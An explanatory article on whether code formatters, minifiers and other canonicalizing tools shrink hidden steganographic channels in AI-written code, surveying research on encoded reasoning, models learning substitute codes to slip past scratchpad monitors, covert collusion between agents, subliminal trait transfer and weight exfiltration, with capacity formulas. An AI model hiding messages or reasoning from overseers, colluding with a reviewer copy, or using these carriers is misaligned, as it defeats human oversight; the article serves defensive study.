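# Do canonicalizing tools shrink hidden channels in AI-written code?

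## What is a hidden channel in code, and what is canonicalization?

Two people who solve the same problem in Python will choose different variable names, spacing and import order, but the computer will do the same thing for both. These choices may still reveal who wrote the program or which tool produced it, and they can spell out a message if the writer and a reader have agreed on how to interpret them. A *hidden channel* is any feature of code that carries information its ordinary reader does not notice, or that the writer keeps from that reader. The specific feature that holds the information, such as spacing, names or import order, is the *carrier*.

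Software teams already run programs that take away much of this freedom, because uniform code is easier to review and small files load faster. A *canonicalizing tool* is a program that maps many equivalent versions of code to one standard version, or at least to fewer versions. Applying such a tool is called *normalization*. These tools matter for oversight because language models now write a large share of new code, often as coding agents that plan, edit and run programs with little human attention. Anyone who supervises such an agent has reason to ask about the *residual capacity* of its code, which is the number of bits a hidden channel can still carry after normalization.

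### One function in two versions

The function below returns the average length of the words in a text, rounded up to a whole number.

Version A:

```python
import math
import re


def mean_length(text):
    # Average word length, rounded up
    words = re.findall(r"\w+", text)
    total = 0
    for word in words:
        total += len(word)
    return math.ceil(total / max(len(words), 1))
```

Version B:

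```python
import re
import math

def mean_length(text):
    # Mean length of a word, rounded up
    tokens = re.findall(r'\w+',text)
    n = 0
    for t in tokens:
        n = n + len(t)
    return math.ceil(n/max(len(tokens),1))
```

A test that looks only at results cannot tell the versions apart. But if a writer and a reader have agreed that Version A means "no" and Version B means "yes", the writer sends one bit by submitting either version. A colleague who checks the file for errors sees only a working function.

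Going from A to B is a *semantics-preserving transformation*, a change to code that leaves its behaviour the same on every input. Even small edits can violate this condition. The parameter keeps the name `text` in both versions because other code may call `mean_length(text=...)`, and a new name would break that call. The lines `total += len(word)` and `n = n + len(t)` are equivalent only because both variables hold integers. With Python lists, `+=` changes the existing list, while `n = n + ...` builds a new one, which can alter results elsewhere in the program.

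The versions differ in eleven places: five in layout (blank lines, quote marks, two commas and a division sign), three in names, and one each in the comment, the order of the imports and the form of the addition. A writer who could set each one independently could choose among 2¹¹ = 2,048 versions, which would encode eleven bits. This is the most the writer could encode, since some combinations would look odd to a reviewer.

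### The prisoners and the warden

Gustavus Simmons introduced the standard model of this situation, the prisoners' problem, in 1983. Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape. All their letters go through the warden, Willie, who will put them in solitary confinement if he finds anything encrypted, so they need to hide the plan in letters that look innocent. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) distinguishes a passive warden, who reads the letters and raises the alarm, from an active warden, who alters them to destroy any hidden message. One of its examples is a twentieth-century censor who kept a telegram's meaning but changed its wording from "father is dead" to "father is deceased". The reply, "is father dead or deceased?", showed that the wording had mattered.

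A canonicalizing tool is an active warden, meaning that it alters messages to disrupt hidden communication. Anderson and Petitcolas described the case of code as a contest between a software author, who marks a program by swapping fragments for equivalent ones, and a pirate, who swaps fragments to destroy the mark. The pirate may be able to block the channel completely if the pirate's tool covers every equivalence the author exploits, but if the author knows equivalences that the tool lacks, part of the mark survives and the channel keeps some residual capacity.

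A canonicalizing tool sorts programs into groups of equivalents and returns the same representative for every member of a group. Write *c*(*p*) for the tool's output on program *p*. If the tool preserves behaviour, *c*(*p*) = *c*(*q*) guarantees that *p* and *q* behave alike. *Disappearing Ink* (2025), a study of code watermarks, uses this rule to collect equivalent programs, since a rewritten program with the same normalized form as the original must be equivalent to it. The experiment used UglifyJS, a JavaScript minifier, because a search for an effective code normalizer had failed. However, a tool can still return different outputs for two programs that behave alike, which leaves the hidden channel some capacity. Running a good tool a second time should also change nothing, a property that the test suite of the import sorter µsort enforces.

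### Four uses of the same freedom

Alice and Bob are practising *steganography*, which means hiding a message so that its existence goes unnoticed. Cryptography makes a message unreadable but leaves it in plain view. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a censor who recognises encrypted traffic can block it.

*Encoded reasoning* is a model's reasoning steps hidden in text that seems to say something else. Here Alice and Bob are the same model, which has to compute with the hidden values as well as store them. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, test whether a model does this by corrupting one hidden value and seeing whether the error spreads. The terminology is not settled. Schulz and colleagues call reasoning hidden in this way "steganographic reasoning"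 and use "encoded reasoning" for text that is openly illegible, while Karpov (2026), in *NEST*, uses "encoded reasoning" for both.

A *code watermark* is a mark that someone deliberately puts into code so that others can check the code's origin later. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (Choi, Gao and Duan, 2026) describes a scheme that writes a model's identifier into the naming style of variables and into eight pairs of equivalent constructions. In the paper's sample function, `num_val <= 1` becomes `1 >= NumVal`. The scheme can be public as long as the key stays secret, so an opponent gains little by spotting the mark and has to make it unreadable instead.

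An unintended fingerprint of style has no sender. *Code stylometry* is the practice of identifying who or what wrote a piece of code from habits of style. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, collected solutions to a standard set of short Python problems from several models. GPT-5's solutions averaged 18 lines, and all of them had a docstring (a descriptive string at the head of a function); Grok 4 Fast's averaged 7 lines, and 17% had one. Such traces are older than language models. When IBM went to court against pirates who had copied the built-in software of its PC-AT, its evidence included the order in which the code saved and restored processor registers. The copyright literature also uses "fingerprinting" to mean that a seller puts a different serial number into each customer's copy, but that mark is deliberate and belongs with watermarks.

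Normalization affects all of these alike, because a formatter evens out spacing regardless of what the spacing was for. A supervisor can therefore remove a carrier without proving intent, but may also destroy a watermark that somebody wanted to keep.

### Who could be reading

When an agent writes the code, Bob could be another agent. Developers increasingly use models to review code, and the reviewer may be a copy of the model that wrote it. Barkhordar and Thapa describe how such a pair could collude through a hidden signal, or simply because the reviewer recognises the code as its own.

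Bob could also be the same agent later. When an agent returns to a repository after losing its working memory, its old files still contain every arbitrary choice it made.

A third possible reader is an outside party. *Conceptual Steganography* (2026), which deals with models' written reasoning rather than with code, mentions corporate espionage, where a collaborator who knows the scheme reads the message without the knowledge of the model's provider or the ordinary recipient. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) proposes a filter on everything an agent sends out, meant to guard against this kind of reader. The filter first canonicalizes the text so that all later checks work on a standard form.

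Finally, the reader could be a future model trained on the code. According to Choi and colleagues, language models already write a substantial fraction of the code that reaches public and private repositories, and large code models memorize parts of their training data. A future model could therefore pick up regularities in today's code without any agreement between writer and reader.

Where the tool runs in the workflow therefore matters as much as its strength. Normalizing only the copy that a reviewing model sees protects against collusion with that reviewer, but any hidden message stays in the repository version, where it can reach later sessions, outsiders and training runs.

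### Where the choices sit

Code offers choices at several depths, and each tool reaches only some of them.

| Layer | What the writer chooses | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | Which character codes produce what the screen shows | No difference |
| Layout | Spaces, line breaks, quote marks | Five differences, such as `"` against `'` |
| Comments | Whether to comment, and in what words | "Average word length" or "Mean length of a word" |
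| Names | What to call variables and functions | `words` or `tokens` |
| Syntax | Which of several equivalent constructions, in which order | `total += …` or `n = n + …`; the order of the imports |
| Algorithm | By what steps to reach the result | Both add up lengths in a loop; joining the words and measuring the result once would also work |
| Behaviour | What to do where the task leaves it open | Both return 0 for a text without words; `None` would be defensible |

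The character layer is the one a human reader cannot inspect by eye. A Cyrillic "о" and a Latin "o" look the same on screen but have different codes, and some characters are invisible. By definition, a semantics-preserving transformation cannot change the behaviour layer. A tool that changed the 0 to `None`, for example, would change what the program does.

Other authors divide the layers more coarsely. *Code stylometry vs formatting and minification* summarizes stylometry research as using lexical, syntactic and layout features. Choi and colleagues rank changes to code in four levels, from formatting through syntactic and structural changes to complete regeneration by another model. They count import order as formatting because, they argue, changing it leaves the program's syntax tree unchanged. This is wrong for Python, because each import is a separate statement and swapping two of them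 swaps two branches of the tree.

### Two kinds of tree

Before a computer can run or translate a program, a parser turns its text into a tree. An *abstract syntax tree* (AST) holds the program's constructs without spacing, comments or other layout. A *concrete syntax tree* (CST) also keeps the individual tokens, including brackets and commas, and the CSTs that code-editing tools use record the white space and comments around them too.

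The documentation of LibCST, a Python library for such tools, shows the difference on a single line, `fn(1, 2)  # calls fn`. Its AST contains a call, the name `fn` and the numbers 1 and 2, but omits the comment, the space between the arguments and the line break at the end. The documentation compares this tree to a JPEG image because the original line can't be recovered from it. A lossless CST keeps enough information to reproduce the line exactly.

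Versions A and B differ in eleven ways. The five differences in layout and the one in the comment disappear in the AST, but the other five remain. The trees list the two imports in opposite order and contain different variable names, and A has a node for augmented assignment where B has an ordinary assignment containing an addition. A docstring in place of the comment would also have remained, because Python treats it as a string in the program.

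### The families of tools

A *formatter* changes the layout of code. Black is a popular formatter for Python, and the front page of its documentation, *The uncompromising code formatter*, says that code formatted with Black looks the same in every project. As a safeguard, Black checks that the syntax trees before and after formatting are effectively equivalent. According to the Black style guide, the tool adjusts the space around a comment but does not change the comment's contents.

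A *linter* checks code against a list of rules and can repair some of the violations. Astral's *The Ruff Linter* divides repairs into safe ones, which should preserve the program's behaviour, and unsafe ones, which may change it or delete comments. Ruff applies only the safe ones by default. Linters can change the syntax layer, but only where someone has written a rule. For example, the rule in Astral's *unsorted-imports (I001)* groups and sorts imports.

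A *minifier* makes source files as small as possible, usually so that they download faster. It strips layout and comments and shortens names. Which names it shortens depends on the settings. The defaults in Python Minifier's *Package Reference* rename local variables but keep global names, because code in other files may refer to them.

A *structural normalizer* rewrites code into a standard form rather than a small one. Barkhordar and Thapa's version removes docstrings, comments and type annotations, renames local variables, parameters and nested functions to `v_0`, `v_1` and so on, and then regenerates the source code from its AST. It keeps top-level function and class names, imported names, attributes and the text inside strings. It therefore removes most of the variation in the layers from layout to names, but leaves most syntax choices unchanged.

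A *compiler* translates source code into instructions for a processor or a virtual machine. It ignores layout and ordinary comments. An optimizing compiler also translates many equivalent constructions into the same instructions, which removes variation in the syntax layer and a little in the algorithm, but its output is hard for people to review.

*Language-model rewriting* means asking a model to rewrite code without changing its behaviour. It can reach the algorithm layer, and Choi and colleagues treat it as something no watermark of their type can survive, since the model chooses all names and constructions again from the program's meaning. But the rewrite is not guaranteed to preserve behaviour, and the model may return different code each time. It is a canonicalizing tool only to the extent that it rewrites Version A and Version B into the same form.

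## Do AI models hide information in what they write?

Running canonicalizing tools on an agent's code is worth the effort only if models are likely to hide something there. Language models can hide short messages when someone tells or trains them to, and some kinds of training lead them to develop simple codes that nobody designed. According to Schulz and colleagues, nobody has yet observed encoded reasoning in a production model. A model can also pass a preference to another model without any intent, through training data unrelated to that preference, including code.

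### Codes that appear under training pressure

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, known as a chain of thought or scratchpad, lets a supervisor follow what the model is doing, and developers may want to train unwelcome statements out of it. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such training in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers and penalising it for forbidden strings in its scratchpad. They did not suggest a code to the model or ask it for one.

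In one task, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, multiplied two numbers. When the researchers banned the asterisk, the model wrote "times". When they banned "times" and several similar words, it used the typesetting command for a multiplication dot. After they banned about 70 synonyms, it used a carrier in the character layer, another Unicode character that looks like an asterisk.

In another task, the same model tracked a coin through a series of flips, with "Heads" and "Tails" on the forbidden list. It learned to write "R" and "L" instead, although only one of the three final training runs did so within six hours. To test whether the model relied on these letters, the researchers started the scratchpad with a fixed letter, regardless of the coin's true state. Accuracy on 320 problems fell from 98% to about 55%, close to guessing. When they supplied the same opening without a letter, accuracy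 stayed at 98%, so the model was relying on its letter code. In a third experiment, the researchers penalised a larger model for using certain names when answering questions about characters in stories. The model began to use substitutes, even for names it had not seen in training.

These results show that a penalty on words can produce an unintended code. But the monitor was only a list of strings, and a person who saw "R" and "L" in a problem about coin flips would soon work out what they meant. Schulz and colleagues therefore don't count this as reasoning hidden in innocent text.

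In *All Code, No Thought*, Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026) prompted and fine-tuned up to ten models to solve maths problems while reasoning in each of 28 ciphers. Models reasoned accurately in well-known ciphers such as rot13, which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Even frontier models struggled to reason in obscure ones, although models could accurately translate the ciphered text into English. A model's skill in a cipher correlated with how common the cipher was in its pretraining data, and improved only slowly with more fine-tuning. A private convention about import order or variable names would presumably be rare in that data too, so it would probably be a poor medium for reasoning, though it could still carry a short message.

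### Messages are easier to hide than reasoning

Schulz and colleagues measured this difference directly. In their experiments, a model answers an ordinary request and uses the form of its answer to record a series of values from a second, hidden task. The prompt supplies these values in the hidden-message condition, while in the encoded-reasoning condition the model has to compute them one after another, for example by following a ball under five moving cups. In a third condition, the model can reason in openly illegible text instead of hiding its reasoning in an ordinary answer.

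| Method | Hidden message | Openly illegible reasoning | Encoded reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples, eight models | Nearly every value correct in the best cases | Only GPT-5.5 beat its own score without a scratchpad | First few values correct, the rest at chance |
| Reinforcement learning, one mid-sized model | Nearly perfect after about 100 training steps | Nearly perfect almost at once | 69% of values correct after 760 steps, where guessing gives 50% |
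| Fine-tuning on worked examples, six models | 300 to 2,100 steps | At most 200 steps | 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as a message, or never learned |

The models that failed seem to have worked out the first few values internally and then written them down, which amounts to sending a message. Schulz and colleagues suspect that encoded reasoning is too demanding because the model must read the previous hidden value, compute the next one, hide it, and write sensible text all at once. They did not test this explanation.

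The one exception was the knapsack problem, in which a model tries several ways of packing weighted items and reports the best. It hardly matters which packings it tries, so these choices can carry information without spoiling the answer. GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models to keep all 24 hidden steps correct from instructions and examples. It solved the hidden task 92% of the time, compared with 46% without a scratchpad. With reinforcement learning, the mid-sized model mastered a nine-step version within about twenty training steps. When the researchers rewarded only the final answer, that model stayed at chance. A model with 397 billion parameters, rewarded the same way, adopted the scheme from its prompt and reached 100% by step 30.

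Code is more like the knapsack problem than ordinary prose is, because a program contains many choices that hardly matter. Schulz and colleagues say variable names deserve particular scrutiny as a channel in agent transcripts, although they ran no experiments on code.

Their experiments estimate what models can learn under favourable conditions, since the researchers described the schemes or asked for them. The estimate could still be too low for the strongest models. Frontier models received just instructions and examples, the weakest of the three methods, and in each setting only the more capable model succeeded.

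### A search for reasoning that nobody asked for

Researchers tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, had developed encoded reasoning on its own. For example, a model might store a bit in the choice between a bulleted and a numbered list and use it some lines later. The researchers took 10,000 correct maths scratchpads from an early version of the model and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them according to standard rules. They then fine-tuned the base model, the version before reasoning training, on the paraphrases. If the original wording contained information the reasoning needed, this model should have done worse than one trained on the originals.

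The two models scored almost the same on MATH, a set of competition problems. Base models that learned from empty scratchpads did poorly, so the steps helped, apparently through their plain meaning. This is good evidence that hidden features of the wording did not play a large part in this model's maths.

The test is weaker evidence about other models and tasks. The paraphrases may have left some carriers in place, or changed them in ways a reader could reverse. Encoded reasoning might also have helped the model during its original training without being necessary afterwards. Roger and Greenblatt had already studied paraphrasing as a defence in 2023. Paraphrasing is a form of language-model rewriting, so the test in effect applied normalization to prose.

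### Detecting collusion between agents

When two agents collude, one hides information for the other to read. Schulz and colleagues cite work by Mathew and colleagues (2024) in which hidden messages between models emerged under reinforcement learning against a monitor. A message can look innocent to any monitor that lacks the key, so Denamganaï (2026) watches the recipient instead of the message in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*.

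The test paraphrases a logged message and replays the recipient's decision with both the original and the paraphrase. It then does the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the recipient's model that has the same role and public history but not the recipient's private instructions or notes. If the message's wording contains a code, paraphrasing it should change the recipient's decision but not the outsider's.

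For each listener *L*, let *p*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* after the original message and *q*(*a*) the probability after the paraphrase. The reaction *d*(*L*) is the average over the sampled turns of

½ Σ |*p*(*a*) − *q*(*a*)|,

where the sum runs over all actions. It is 0 if the paraphrase changes nothing and 1 if the listener acts completely differently. The score is *d*(partner) − *d*(outsider), after a correction for random variation in the replies.

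Denamganaï tried this in a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers. In the markets with a code, one seller, the speaker, used the first letter of its messages to tell another seller whether to hold or lower its price. The score was 0.59 with the code alone, and 0.48 to 0.53 when the speaker also stated an intention in plain words. In the three kinds of market without a code, it was between −0.10 and −0.01. A monitor that read only the speaker's messages reported no collusion in any of the 50 markets. A monitor that read every seller's messages flagged nine of the ten markets without collusion, because sellers free to write their own messages openly discussed minimum prices.

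The experiment validates a detector but gives no evidence that agents secretly collude on their own. A script wrote the speaker's messages, and the researcher gave the partner the code in its instructions. All the agents ran on one model in one type of market, and none of them tried to evade the test. The method also misses codes that depend on a message's meaning rather than its wording.

The test also gives a lower score when a convention is stored in the model's weights, because an outsider that is the same model shares the convention and reacts as the partner does. When a model reviews code written by a copy of itself, the outsider would therefore have to be a different model. In other respects the test should suit code well, because a formatter can replace the paraphraser. If a reviewer changes its verdict when only the layout changes, the layout influenced it. A formatter that preserves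 the code's behaviour would also be more dependable than Denamganaï's paraphraser, which kept the meaning in 151 of 160 cases in the later markets.

### Traits that pass through training data

*Subliminal learning* is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) summarise the main experiment in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student", another copy of the same model, on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers with broadly harmful behaviour also passed it on through numbers.

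Cloud and colleagues found the effect in code too. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the code experiment with a different model and added tasks such as news summaries and lists of minerals. Animal preferences passed from one model to another in every task they tried, though not for every animal. Nearly all the direct evidence about code comes from subliminal learning, because the experiments on encoded reasoning and collusion used maths, puzzles, stories and market messages. Even research on subliminal learning has focused mostly on number sequences.

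Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how a teacher model can pass a love of owls to a student model through numbers. The teacher's instruction shifts its internal activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes everything it writes. A student that learns to imitate the text acquires a similar shift, which also changes its answers about animals. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher as it wrote, the student acquired almost none of the preference. They found the same mechanism in code and in paraphrased prose.

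This also explains why the effect is strongest between copies of the same model, because different models represent the same concept with different directions. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can cross between different models when the training prompts cover a wide range of subjects. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the effect from preferences to learned capabilities.

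Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied students trained with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on context. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) matched the one from training, but in only 13% with no system prompt. Later experiments weakened the first objection, because the effect appeared with add-ons of every size and when the whole model was trained, given a suitable learning rate and enough data.

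### Does rewriting the data stop the transfer?

Paraphrasing does not stop the transfer if the biased model does the paraphrasing. Gisler and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had it reword sentences on other subjects. They kept only the paraphrases that a second model judged faithful, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on them. When the loved animal was the dolphin, this copy chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The difference was 11 points for eagles and between 2 and 3 points for wolves and elephants, and the result for owls was not statistically significant. The preference for dolphins transferred almost as strongly when the sentences said unpleasant things about dolphins.

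This experiment shows that wording alone can carry a trait, but not whether a clean model could remove the trait by rewriting a biased model's text, which is closer to what a canonicalizing tool does. Blank and colleagues' explanation suggests it might, since the new wording would come from a model without the teacher's shift. However, in *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a hidden sentiment still passed on through prose training data after a different model had paraphrased every answer. A faithful paraphrase keeps the choice of what to say, and that choice can hold information too.

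Egan and colleagues remove the trait from the student's weights rather than from the data. They fine-tune copies of one base model on several datasets from the same teacher and record how each dataset changes the weights. Useful skills change the weights by different amounts across datasets, while the trait changes them in nearly the same way. If Δ̄ is the average change and the matrix *S* describes how the changes vary between datasets, then *S*⁻¹Δ̄ points roughly towards the trait, because *S*⁻¹ shrinks the directions that vary most. Subtracting this direction removed the animal preferences without harming performance on the tasks they measured, which did not include coding. Unlike a formatter, which needs only the files, this method needs access to the student's weights.

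Nobody appears to have tested whether formatting code, minifying it or renaming its identifiers stops the transfer. Cloud and colleagues proved that a small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher. Their theorem covers the output as the teacher wrote it, so it doesn't show whether the transfer survives after a tool changes the code. Nief and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal in number sequences to the few points where a biased teacher and its student would predict different next tokens, and that excluding those tokens from training eliminated the effect.

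In code, some of these points may fall on spaces or names, which tools can standardize, and others on the choice of algorithm, which most tools don't change. If normalization made a biased teacher's programs statistically identical to an unbiased teacher's, a student could not learn the bias from them, but any remaining difference could still transmit it.

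## How is the capacity of a hidden channel measured?

How much information a leftover difference in code can carry depends on how many forms the writer can choose from and how often each form appears in ordinary code. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, combines these two factors into a capacity measured in bits.

### What a choice can hold

The *entropy* of a choice is the average amount of information a reader gains by learning which form the writer picked. If form *x* occurs with probability *p*(*x*), the entropy is

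*H* = Σ *p*(*x*) · log₂(1/*p*(*x*)).

When *n* forms are equally likely, this sum equals log₂(*n*). A free choice between single and double quotes holds 1 bit. Three imports can be arranged in six orders, so their order can hold log₂(6), or about 2.6 bits. In general, the order of *N* items that can be arranged freely holds log₂(*N*!) bits.

Programmers rarely use all forms equally often, though. If one way of writing a loop occurs 1% of the time, the choice of whether to use it has an entropy of 0.01 × log₂(100) + 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.08 bits. A writer could encode a full bit in each loop by using the rare form half the time, but a reviewer who counted would then find it in about 50 of every 100 loops instead of 1.

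The same limit applies to whole texts. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies thieves who hide a model's weights in its own answers. If those answers must be statistically identical to ordinary ones, the hidden data they carry can't exceed the entropy of ordinary answers. Existing schemes for hiding data in language-model text come close to this limit, but they assume that nothing alters the text before it reaches the recipient, as a canonicalizing tool would.

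The entropies of separate choices add up only when the choices are independent. A programmer who puts the first string of a file in double quotes will nearly always do the same with the rest, so later strings add almost no capacity if the code has to look ordinary.

### What reaches the reader

Entropy describes the writer's side. To find out how much arrives, let *M* be the message and *M̂* the reader's reconstruction of it. Their *mutual information* is

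*I*(*M*; *M̂*) = *H*(*M*) − *H*(*M* | *M̂*),

where *H*(*M* | *M̂*) is the uncertainty about the message that remains once the reconstruction is known. If a random bit arrives wrong 10% of the time, whichever value it has, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits and the mutual information 0.53. At 50% errors it is zero. At 100% errors it is a full bit again, because a reader who is always wrong only has to reverse every answer. The *capacity* of a channel is the highest mutual information that any way of encoding messages can achieve.

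Many researchers estimate capacity from the reader's accuracy *a* alone, as 1 − *H*(*a*), where *H*(*a*) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities *a* and 1 − *a*. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* explains why this estimate can never show that a channel is fully closed. Suppose a tool has erased the carrier, so the reader's program always outputs 0. If 520 of 1,000 random bits happen to be 0, the program's accuracy is 52%, and the formula gives about 0.001 bits for a channel that carries nothing. Mutual information computed from the full table of sent and received bits is exactly zero, because the output never changes.

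Small samples also inflate estimated mutual information when the output varies. The paper therefore subtracts (*r* − 1)(*c* − 1)/(2*N* ln 2) from the estimate, where *r* and *c* are the numbers of distinct sent and received values and *N* is the number of trials. For 1,000 trials that each send one bit, the correction is 0.0007 bits.

### A tool cannot add to the message

Let *P* be the program that carries the message and *c*(*P*) the version a canonicalizing tool returns. If the tool has no access to the message except through *P*, then

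*I*(*M*; *c*(*P*)) ≤ *I*(*M*; *P*).

This is the *data processing inequality*. It holds because a reader who has *P* can run the tool herself, so she can't learn anything about the message from *c*(*P*) that she couldn't learn from *P*. Running a second tool can't raise the amount either. In the running example, a tool that standardized only the five layout differences would reduce the 2,048 possible versions to 64, and the eleven bits to six. A tool that changed none of the carriers would leave all eleven bits, so how much each tool removes still has to be measured.

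The condition about access may not hold in practice. A rewriting model that shares the agent's conversation may have access to the message there. A formatter may read its settings from a file that the agent wrote, and those settings could add information to code that had none. The inequality still holds if *P* includes the conversation in the first case and the settings file in the second.

Denamganaï applies the inequality to a paraphraser that is given a text but not the secret it encodes. If the paraphrase depends only on the text's meaning, it can carry no more information about the secret than the entropy of the meaning. The equivalent for code would be a tool that returned one standard program for each behaviour, so the writer could hide information only in the choice of behaviour.

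### Testing a defence by attacking it

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, developed a way to measure the hidden information that gets past a defence. They first showed that a hidden message could be useful to a model by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo to agree with a user's politics. The model had to infer these from the user's birth year and opinion of the president elected when the user was a certain age. This required working out the election year, which the training examples taught the model to record by choosing one of 18 opening sentences. That choice can carry at most log₂(18) ≈ 4.2 bits. The model agreed with the user 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it answered directly. Random opening sentences didn't help. Even with 2,000 worked examples, two of the six training runs failed to learn the scheme properly.

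In a test of one defence, an encoder received a question and a random string of bits, and wrote an answer with the bits hidden inside. A second model paraphrased the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the bits from the paraphrase. A judge scored the quality of both versions against a reference answer. The quality score matters because a defender could remove every hidden bit by deleting the text, and an encoder could hide many bits in an answer that nobody would accept.

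If the message has *n* bits and the decoder recovers it perfectly in a fraction *f* of trials, Roger and Greenblatt estimate the capacity as

*C* = *n* − *f* · log₂(1/*f*) − (1 − *f*) · log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − *f*)).

The first term is the entropy of the message, and the other two are the uncertainty that remains after decoding. The decoded message is correct with probability *f*, and with probability 1 − *f* it could be any of the other 2ⁿ − 1 messages. For *n* = 6 and *f* = 0.5, the formula gives 6 − 0.5 − 3.49, or about 2 bits. This is less than half of six because the reader doesn't know which messages arrived intact. For long messages, the estimate approaches *f* · *n*. For six-bit messages decoded by pure guessing, where *f* = 1/64, it is zero.

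The formula treats every imperfect message as completely scrambled, so it can underestimate the capacity. Suppose each of the six bits flips independently 11% of the time. The message then arrives intact in about half the trials, and the formula again gives 2 bits, but the true capacity is 3. Roger and Greenblatt tried two other estimates, one that treats the bits as separate channels and one that counts how many bits flipped, and their conclusions stayed the same.

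The tests used 256 open-ended instructions and 254 maths questions. The encoders used two watermarking techniques and four schemes that prompted a model, mostly GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo did the paraphrasing, because a weaker model should be less able to read a hidden message and pass it on. Several schemes hid multiple bits per answer before paraphrasing, but almost all conveyed fewer than 2 afterwards. The paper's headline figure of at most 3 bits per kilobyte comes from this result. Only the schemes that reduced answer quality the most conveyed more than 1 bit per answer after paraphrasing.

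This result depends partly on the best paraphraser having seen the question and been instructed to keep only what helped to answer it. An invented acronym could still survive because the paraphraser could not detect that it was invented, so Roger and Greenblatt added a judge to penalise suspicious answers. One scheme transmitted about 2 bits per answer despite both defences. Paraphrasing barely reduced quality on the maths questions, but on the open-ended instructions it reduced by 8% the share of answers that the judge preferred to the reference.

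Both sets of answers were prose, and Roger and Greenblatt warn that code may be harder to paraphrase. For example, the order of two function calls might carry a message, but determining whether they can be swapped may require a deep understanding of the codebase. Roger and Greenblatt suggest that code would need reliable standardization techniques, and that coding standards could limit such optional choices from the start.

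### Counting choices and testing schemes

Capacity can be estimated in two ways. Counting the available choices, weighted by how common they are, gives an upper limit on how much a writer can hide while still looking ordinary. Testing a particular scheme gives a lower limit, because a better scheme might hide more.

The two can differ widely. In Roger and Greenblatt's data, the answers of Llama 2 7B, a small open model, had an entropy of roughly 600 bits per kilobyte, while the longest messages in the instruction-based schemes were 30 bits long. Nobody knows how much of that difference a more skilful encoder could use, or how much of it would survive paraphrasing.

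A ceiling depends on a complete list of carriers, since any carrier left off the list adds uncounted bits. Calculating the ceiling also requires an estimate of how often each form occurs in ordinary code, and an agent's ordinary code may differ from a human's. But if the count is complete, the ceiling applies to every scheme, including those that nobody has invented yet.

A floor has the opposite weakness. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* finds no residual capacity for most of its fifteen encoders, but this result covers only those encoders and their decoders. Roger and Greenblatt's figure of 3 bits is also a floor in this sense, though they present it as a cautious upper estimate. They reason that their encoders were probably stronger than any a model would devise by itself, because people spent many hours designing them, and the encoder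 and decoder could run elaborate programs and agree on secrets in advance. But they concede that future models might find irregularities in language that no human would think of, and that a much weaker paraphraser might not keep up.

Denamganaï cites later experiments by Mathew and colleagues that found more robust schemes. One-bit messages optimised against paraphrasers still arrived correctly more than 90% of the time on the same set of maths questions. This is compatible with a capacity of 3 bits per kilobyte, but it shows that a low-capacity channel can reliably carry a yes or no.

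Whether a given capacity is dangerous depends on the length of the secret. A writer needs at least *S*/*C* messages to deliver a secret of *S* bits without errors through a channel that carries *C* bits per message. At 2 bits per file, a 128-bit encryption key takes at least 64 files. Model weights are far larger, so limiting the channel can greatly slow their theft. Rinberg and colleagues' system does this by checking whether a model would have produced a given answer, which leaves a thief less than 0.5% of the traffic to hide data in. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

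### Measuring what a reader can do with the message

Counting bits also doesn't measure how useful they are. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) measure hidden information by how much it improves the decisions of someone who can read it. They compare a receiver, who knows the secret code if there is one, with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know it. Both receive the same text.

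Both agents attempt a task *X* with a known correct answer *Y*, first without the text *Z* and then with it. Let *U*(*Y* | *X*) be the best average score an agent can reach without the text, and *U*(*Y* | *X*, *Z*) the best it can reach with it. The text's *usable information* for that agent is the improvement,

*I*(*Z* → *Y*) = *U*(*Y* | *X*, *Z*) − *U*(*Y* | *X*).

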